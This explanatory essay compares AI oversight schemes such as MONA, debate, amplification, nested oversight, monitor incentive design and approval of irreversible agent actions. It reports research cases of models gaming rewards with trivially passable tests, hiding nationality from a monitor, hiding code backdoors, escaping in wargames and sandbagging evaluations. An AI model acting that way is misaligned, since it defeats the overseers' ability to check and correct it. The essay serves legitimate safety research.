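In one experiment, a Gemini model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. It earned a reward for correct tests and another for code that passed them. Under ordinary training, it learned to write correct but very simple tests that poor code could pass. It earned a high reward, but its programs did badly on a separate set of thorough tests. With MONA, the reward for passing could no longer influence how the model wrote the tests. The model earned less reward but wrote better programs, although its training used the same ratings.

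In another experiment, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers had built the data so that using nationality would raise the score. Under ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of the summary. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably and an English teacher's identical finances with suspicion, and a monitor that looked for mentions of nationality did not catch this. The MONA model's decisions did not depend on nationality, and it scored about as well as possible without using it.

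The protection depends on how the overseer forms the approval. Farquhar and colleagues describe a range of options, including these:

| Basis for approval | What the agent can learn | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the step would help the overseer finish the task personally | Plans the overseer could carry out | Most restrictive |
| Whether the step looks useful if the agent continues | Plans the overseer can understand but not carry out | A step may only look useful |
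| A forecast by a research team or prediction market | Plans that better-informed people understand | Forecasters may predict that a trick will succeed without reporting it |
| The result when someone else completes the task | Whatever leads to a good result | Multi-step tricks can return |

They tested a version of the last option by having a fixed model make the loan decision and using its score as the approval. The agent again learned to hide nationality in its summaries, this time to steer the fixed model.

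MONA does not prevent tricks that fit into a single step, such as flattering the rater or writing a program that hard-codes the expected test answers. An agent can also still earn reward by making each step look better than it is. Designers therefore have to choose steps small enough for the overseer to judge, which may be difficult with a very capable agent.

MONA's drawback is that the agent can't learn good strategies that the overseer fails to appreciate. In a 2016 match, the Go program AlphaGo played a move that top players first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An agent trained with MONA would be unlikely to learn such a move, because the overseer would not have approved it. Designers can let the agent take a few future rewards into account, but this also made reward hacking more likely in a simulated grid. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the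 systems of early 2025, since developers could probably still detect and fix most reward hacking. They consider it more useful where hidden failures would be unacceptable and nobody trusts the monitor to catch them all.

MONA couples an agent to human judgement more tightly than weak-to-strong training does, because a good result later can't make up for a step the overseer disliked. This also preserves more of the overseer's mistakes. A weak-to-strong student may learn to ignore a mistaken label, but a MONA agent gets no later reward from which it could learn that a rejected step was good. As in debate training, a model would probably have to replace the human overseer, and that model's systematic errors would affect every step the agent learns.

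## Criteria for comparing the proposals

Anyone choosing a scheme needs criteria, because whether a system should learn to correct for its overseer's mistakes depends on what the system is for. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Evan Hubinger used four criteria to judge proposals including amplification, debate and recursive reward modelling.

| Criterion | Question | What it leaves out about people |
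|---|---|---|
| Outer alignment | If a model really pursued the goal it trains on, would we like that model? | Whether anyone could still correct the goal later |
| Inner alignment | Will training produce a model that pursues this goal and not another? | How reliably people can inspect a model, and for how long |
| Training competitiveness | Could a team with a reasonable lead afford the training without losing its lead? | Tired raters, who cost the same and rate worse |
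| Performance competitiveness | Would the finished system do the jobs people want advanced AI for? | What happens to the work once a person has to review it |

Hubinger calls competitiveness "a bit of a murky concept", but includes it because a proposal to do nothing would be safe and useless. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) later renamed training competitiveness "implementation competitiveness", meaning how hard a method is to carry out.

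Applying the criteria to amplification mostly raises further questions. Outer alignment depends on whether a huge tree of people consulting one another would reach good conclusions. Inner alignment depends on whether a person with an earlier model's help could spot deception before the new model learned to hide it. Performance depends on whether the tree could reproduce sudden insights, if hard problems need them.

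A scheme could also meet all four criteria after human judgement had stopped mattering. If a model learned a good goal early in training and its raters then stopped reading its answers, the model would still be aligned and competitive, but nobody could steer it anymore.

### Criteria that can be measured

Later experiments make it possible to ask more specific questions about the human side:

- Does a changed human judgement change the outcome? A developer can reverse a known share of the ratings, retrain the model and see whether it behaves differently.
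- Does honesty win? The agent score difference measures this.
- How much human time does each decision take? Vidmar (2026) quotes figures in which AI saves 11 hours a week and checking its work uses up 6.4 of them.
- Does the judge stay accurate while an AI trains on its verdicts?
- How much harm do the overseer's mistakes do? Random and systematic mistakes need separate tests.
- Does the scheme still work when the AI improves and the overseer doesn't?

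These criteria can conflict. A model that learns to ignore scattered wrong ratings may also ignore the one rater who noticed a real problem. Tight coupling can also be harmful. *Human Review as the AI Bottleneck* (Fuqua, 2026) describes a Yale randomised trial with more than 500 professionals, in which stronger models produced better work until a person reviewed it. Reviewers often made the strongest models' work worse by editing it back towards the average.

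### How oversight changes as the gap grows

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had language models play four games, each between an overseer and an opponent trying to get past it.

| Game | The opponent's aim | The overseer's task | As models improve | Estimated oversight success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Survive as the secret killer among five villagers | Identify the killer and vote them out | Both sides improve, overseers faster | 13.5% |
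| Debate | Persuade a judge over three rounds | Pick the right answer | Judges improve, debaters hardly do | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Hide a fault in a working program | Spot the altered program | Both improve, attackers faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Escape from a fictional AI company in five simulated months | Prevent the escape | Overseers improve, escapers hardly do | 9.4% |

Each model received two skill ratings per game, one for each role. The ratings use the Elo scale from chess, where

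$$P(\text{overseer wins}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(\text{opponent's rating} - \text{overseer's rating})/400}}$$

An overseer with the same rating as its opponent has a 50% chance of winning, and one rated 400 points lower has about a 9% chance. The researchers then compared these ratings with each model's general capability, measured by its score on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on chatbots' answers. They expected that as general capability rises, models would first be too weak to play, then improve, and finally play perfectly. Results from a simple counting game roughly followed this pattern.

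The last column of the table gives the estimated success rate when the opponent's general capability is 400 points above the overseer's. For debate, the rate is 51.7%, barely above the 50% a judge would get by guessing. In every game, success generally falls as the capability gap grows.

The exact percentages deserve little weight. The models' general scores ranged from 1,103 to 1,377, a spread of 274 points, so the results for a 400-point gap are extrapolated from the fitted lines. The models were also far weaker than today's, and the opponents were prompted to deceive. In Backdoor Code, more capable attackers wrote working backdoors more often, but not subtler ones.

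The different slopes, which show how much each side gains from greater capability, are more useful to a designer. In a good oversight task, the overseer has the advantage when both sides are equally capable, and gains more than the opponent from greater capability.

### What a chain of overseers adds

A wide gap can be divided into smaller ones. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight and assume that every step has to succeed. If capability helps both sides equally, their formula becomes

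$$P(\text{all } n \text{ steps succeed}) = \left(1 + 10^{(G/n - A)/400}\right)^{-n}$$

where *G* is the whole capability gap and *A* is the overseer's advantage over an equally capable opponent, both in rating points. For a gap of 800 points, the results are:

| Steps | Overseer has a 400-point advantage | Overseer has no advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 25% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 33% | 0.3% |
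| 8 | 27% | 0.03% |

A chain helps only if the overseer already has an advantage in the task, and beyond some length each extra step adds more risk than it removes. Even the best chain considered here fails two-thirds of the time.

The formula also treats each step as a separate game. In a real chain, a deceptive model that passed one check would become the next overseer and could let its successor through. Repeated use also adds risk. If a whole chain fails 1% of the time, the chance of at least one failure passes 50% after 69 uses.

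### Using incentives when checking is limited

An overseer who can't check an AI's work might still reward it in a way that makes good work its best option. Mechanism design, a branch of economics, studies how to write rules that do this for people who have private information and their own interests. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) applies it to a strong AI and a weak monitor.

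Suppose the AI must choose what share of a budget to spend on testing. The right share is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and only the AI knows it. The person's loss is the square of the AI's error. The AI may be biased and aim 0.3 too high. The monitor doesn't know the right share, but it knows the AI's bias, perhaps from reading the AI's reasoning. The monitor is also biased and prefers a share that is 0.1 too high.

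The person can give the monitor more or less power. Their formulas give these losses:

| What the monitor may do | Person's loss, unbiased AI | Person's loss, biased AI | Best when the chance of a biased AI is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve the AI's choice or impose a share of 0.5 | 0 | 0.090 | Below 9% |
| Limit the AI to a range of shares | 0.003 | 0.063 | 9% to 12% |
| Set the AI's rewards | 0.010 | 0.010 | Above 12% |

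A monitor that can only approve lets the biased AI go ahead, although the person's loss would have been slightly smaller (0.083) with the fixed share of 0.5. If the monitor can set a range, it caps the biased AI at 0.9. If it can set rewards, it makes the AI aim exactly where the monitor wants, which is 0.1 too high. Giving a monitor more power is therefore worthwhile only if the AI is likely enough to be more biased than the monitor.

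The person can do better by restricting the monitor to a menu of reward rules, one for each bias the AI might have. The right rule cancels the AI's bias, while a wrong one sometimes leads the AI to take an extreme action that the monitor would dislike even more than the person's preferred choice. Bergemann and colleagues prove that, with this menu, the monitor will pick the right rule and the AI will make the person's ideal choice. The person doesn't have to check the AI's work and needs to know only an upper limit on the monitor's bias.

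This result moves the difficulty from checking the AI's work to knowing its bias exactly. If an honest monitor underestimates the bias by 0.05, the AI will take the extreme action 5% of the time, which makes this kind of deterrent unsuitable for irreversible actions. The proof also assumes that rewards cost nothing and that the AI responds to them perfectly.

Incentives may not reveal what an AI can do, either, because a capable system can deliberately fail a test. In a related model, the AI reports its abilities and bias before the designer sets its permissions. If more capable AIs are less biased, the designer can do as well as if it knew both. If more capable AIs are more biased, the reports are useless and the designer should give every AI the same permissions.

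### What must hold before anyone relies on a scheme

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outline one for an agent that does AI research inside the company that built it. The agent works in an offline datacentre for perhaps 12 hours and sends back a paper, after which the company resets the datacentre. The argument that the agent won't sabotage the research rests on four claims:

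1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game nearly as well as possible.
2. An agent that plays this well gives wrong answers in only a small share of cases.
3. That share stays small during use, because debate training continues.
4. So few errors can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

The first claim fails if the agent avoids trying a strategy because training would reinforce it. Researchers call this exploration hacking, and Buhl and colleagues know of no reliable way to rule it out. Kenton and colleagues offer some evidence about whether training stabilises, from matches between saved versions of their debaters. The critic seemed to stop improving about 25% of the way through training and the solver at about 40%. But the solver was still less accurate than a model trained on verified answers, so training can stabilise without producing good play.

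The second claim requires a protocol that obfuscated arguments can't defeat, answers that don't depend on tiny changes in probability, and human judgement without large systematic errors. Kenton and colleagues also report a discouraging result. They used an answer key to reward a critic for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, but the critic improved only slowly, although the same model could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones. A debater may therefore know which answer is right and still struggle to convince the judge.

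The other two claims confine the argument to low-stakes settings, in which a few bad decisions can do only limited damage. A rough measure of the exposure is

$$\text{worst damage from one decision} \times \text{decisions before the next retraining}$$

If a bad decision can lose the company at most 200 and the company retrains the agent every 50 decisions, it can lose at most 10,000 between retrainings. But retraining the agent won't restore the company's only backup if a single decision destroys it.

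Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions and 0.5% of them, or five, are bad. If sabotage takes 20 coordinated bad actions, five aren't enough, even if the agent picks the most harmful ones. If sabotage takes only one, the same error rate gives no protection.

Buhl and colleagues suggest that debating several possible actions before the agent takes one might extend the argument to higher stakes. They also say that the whole argument is not strong with current techniques. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) raises the broader objection that alignment safety cases tend to justify a system after it has been developed, but should guide how hazards are handled throughout its life.

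### The proposals compared

In this table, M means somebody has measured the result, A means it rests on an argument or calculation, and U means it is unknown.

| Criterion | Direct approval | Routing | Critics | Debate | Amplification | Weak-to-strong training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The training goal is right | A: as good as the reviewer | A: as good as whoever decides | A: better-informed ratings | A: truth, under ideal play | A: whatever a tree of people would conclude | M: weak on human preferences |
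| The model adopts the goal | U | U | U | U | U | U |
| Cost of training | A: none | A: low | A: needs examples of flaws | M: more training steps | M: about double the computation, on puzzles | A: close to ordinary training |
| Performance of the result | M: often below the better of person and AI | M: from −0.3 to +1.6 points | M: more flaws found, some false | M: +2 points in maths | M: book summaries below human ones | M: from near 0% to almost 80% of the gap |
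| A changed judgement changes the outcome | M: often weakly | A: only in cases a person sees | M: people mostly filter the critic's findings | U: a model usually judges | A: less with each round | M: if labels are consistent |
| Honesty wins | M: people called biased advisers helpful | M: confidence scores missed deception | U | A: yes, under ideal play; M: mixed in training | A: imitation gives less reason to deceive | A: not if predicting the rater pays better |
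| Human time per decision | A: a review of every case | M: about 15% of cases in the best study | M: slightly more per review | A: little, once a model judges | M: under a fiftieth, for books | A: one unaided label |
| The judge withstands optimisation | U | U | M: a fixed critic did not help | M: yes with short critiques, no without | U | M: longer training can copy more errors |
| The scheme tolerates mistakes | A: no | A: poorly | M: critics catch some | A: random ones only | M: errors built up in books | M: scattered ones only |
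| It works as the gap widens | M: people accept more wrong code | A: fewer cases suit people | U | A: near chance at 400 points | U | M: depends on the task |

Direct approval looks worst partly because researchers have tested it on so many people. Amplification has fewer bad results, but also far fewer realistic tests. Debate is the only scheme here with good evidence that a judge can withstand prolonged training against it, but that evidence comes from maths problems judged by a model.

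The schemes also serve different purposes. Weak-to-strong training influences what a model tends to do but can't stop a particular payment, while a person with a veto can stop the payment but can't rate 100,000 training examples.

### Approving an agent's irreversible actions

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* states that people cannot approve every action as AI agents take on longer tasks. It recommends matching oversight to each action's risk, sensitivity and reversibility, and relaxing it only as an agent proves reliable.

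How much work this leaves for people depends on the job. According to gu-log's *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (2026), only 0.8% of the agent actions in an Anthropic study were irreversible. In the simulated online retailer that Canale and Soulis built for *ReplayRCA* (2026), about 26% of an agent's steps needed a check.

For eight actions a day, the best choice is to have a person approve each one, with a critic supplying evidence the person can test, such as the original order and the refund policy. The company should select these actions by what they do, not by the agent's confidence. Claude Code already works partly this way, using a separate classifier that looks for destructive, irreversible or unauthorised actions (*Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp*, 2026).

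The approval has to involve a real check. Suppose 1% of irreversible actions are harmful, an automated check catches 89% of those, and a human review costs 10. The automated check then misses harmful actions amounting to about 0.11% of all actions. In Anthropic's test with dangerous commands, people caught only about 5% of those the automated check missed. At that rate, a review pays for itself only if a harmful action costs more than about 180,000. If better evidence let reviewers catch half, the break-even point would fall to about 18,000.

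Reviewing 260 actions a day at ten minutes each would take 43 hours, more than five people can do in a working day. The company should first make fewer actions irreversible, for example by holding emails for an hour and capping refunds. A cap limits the damage without anyone having to know the right amount, like the permitted range in Bergemann and colleagues' model. People can then review the actions that remain.

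An AI supervisor could help with the rest, but the company should test it on live decisions. Canale and Soulis let five AI supervisors review agents' irreversible actions before they took effect and replace one action per run. They then restored the simulation to that moment and compared the agent's success after the replacement with its success after repeating the original action. GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best models at diagnosing failed runs afterwards, but it was the weakest live supervisor, scoring 14.5 points lower at prevention than at diagnosis on the same runs. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a small open-weight model, was statistically tied with the best supervisor. The agents were making honest mistakes, so the results may not apply to an agent that hides what it is doing.

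### Rating long research reports for training

Suppose a developer is training a model to write research reports and wants 100,000 reports rated. If an expert needs four hours per report, rating them all would take 400,000 hours. A single wrong rating does little harm, but the model can learn to exploit systematic mistakes in the ratings.

Resistance to optimisation therefore matters most, which favours debate training with short critiques. A weaker model would judge each report after reading a critique from a model trained alongside the writer. The judge could check some claims separately, as in amplification, such as whether a cited paper contains the figure the report gives. It should also judge the report as a whole, to look for omissions.

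The developer can find out beforehand whether this is likely to work. Elasky and colleagues propose auditing whether the critic outperforms the judge and whether the judge checks the critic's claims, the two conditions that distinguished their successful pairs. A few hundred reports with known errors would be enough for a first test.

Debate also makes training slower. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the game stable, and used only half of each batch to train the solver. For 100,000 reports, the extra computation is probably still cheaper than 400,000 hours of expert work.

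Experts would remain involved by rating random samples of reports during training, without seeing the judge's verdicts. Rating 100 reports at each of four stages would take 1,600 hours. The difference between two such samples has a margin of error of about 14 points, so experts could detect a drop like the 18-point one in the school-maths experiment on judge hacking but could easily miss a five-point decline. The developer should decide in advance how large a drop will stop the training, or the experts' ratings may have no effect on it.

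This choice is less certain than the one for irreversible actions, because nobody has shown that debate training protects a judge who reads long reports.

If there were only 50 reports, experts could rate them all in 200 hours with a critic's help, and debate training wouldn't be worth setting up. The choice can also depend on the stakes. If a single report will decide whether a company releases a dangerous system, an average error rate is not enough. Buhl and colleagues would put such a report through several debates and use it only if it passed every one. But all of the debates could miss a flaw that the judge can't recognise, so experts should also repeat the experiments on which the conclusion depends.

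| Situation | First choice | Second choice | Poor choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 reports for training | Expert ratings with a critic | Unaided expert ratings | Debate training |
| 100,000 reports for training | Debate training with short critiques and expert audits | Ratings of separate parts, with expert audits | Expert ratings of every report |
| One report that decides a dangerous release | Experts repeat the key experiments | Experts read the report with a critic | A model judge alone |
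| 8 irreversible actions a day | A person approves each, with evidence to test | An automated check alone | Routing by the agent's confidence |
| 260 irreversible actions a day | Caps and delays, then approval of the rest | An automated check, with approval of the largest | One person approves them all |

Even with caps and delays, there may be too many dangerous actions for people to examine properly. None of the six schemes has strong enough evidence to be relied on in that case, so the company should not give the agent the power to take those actions.
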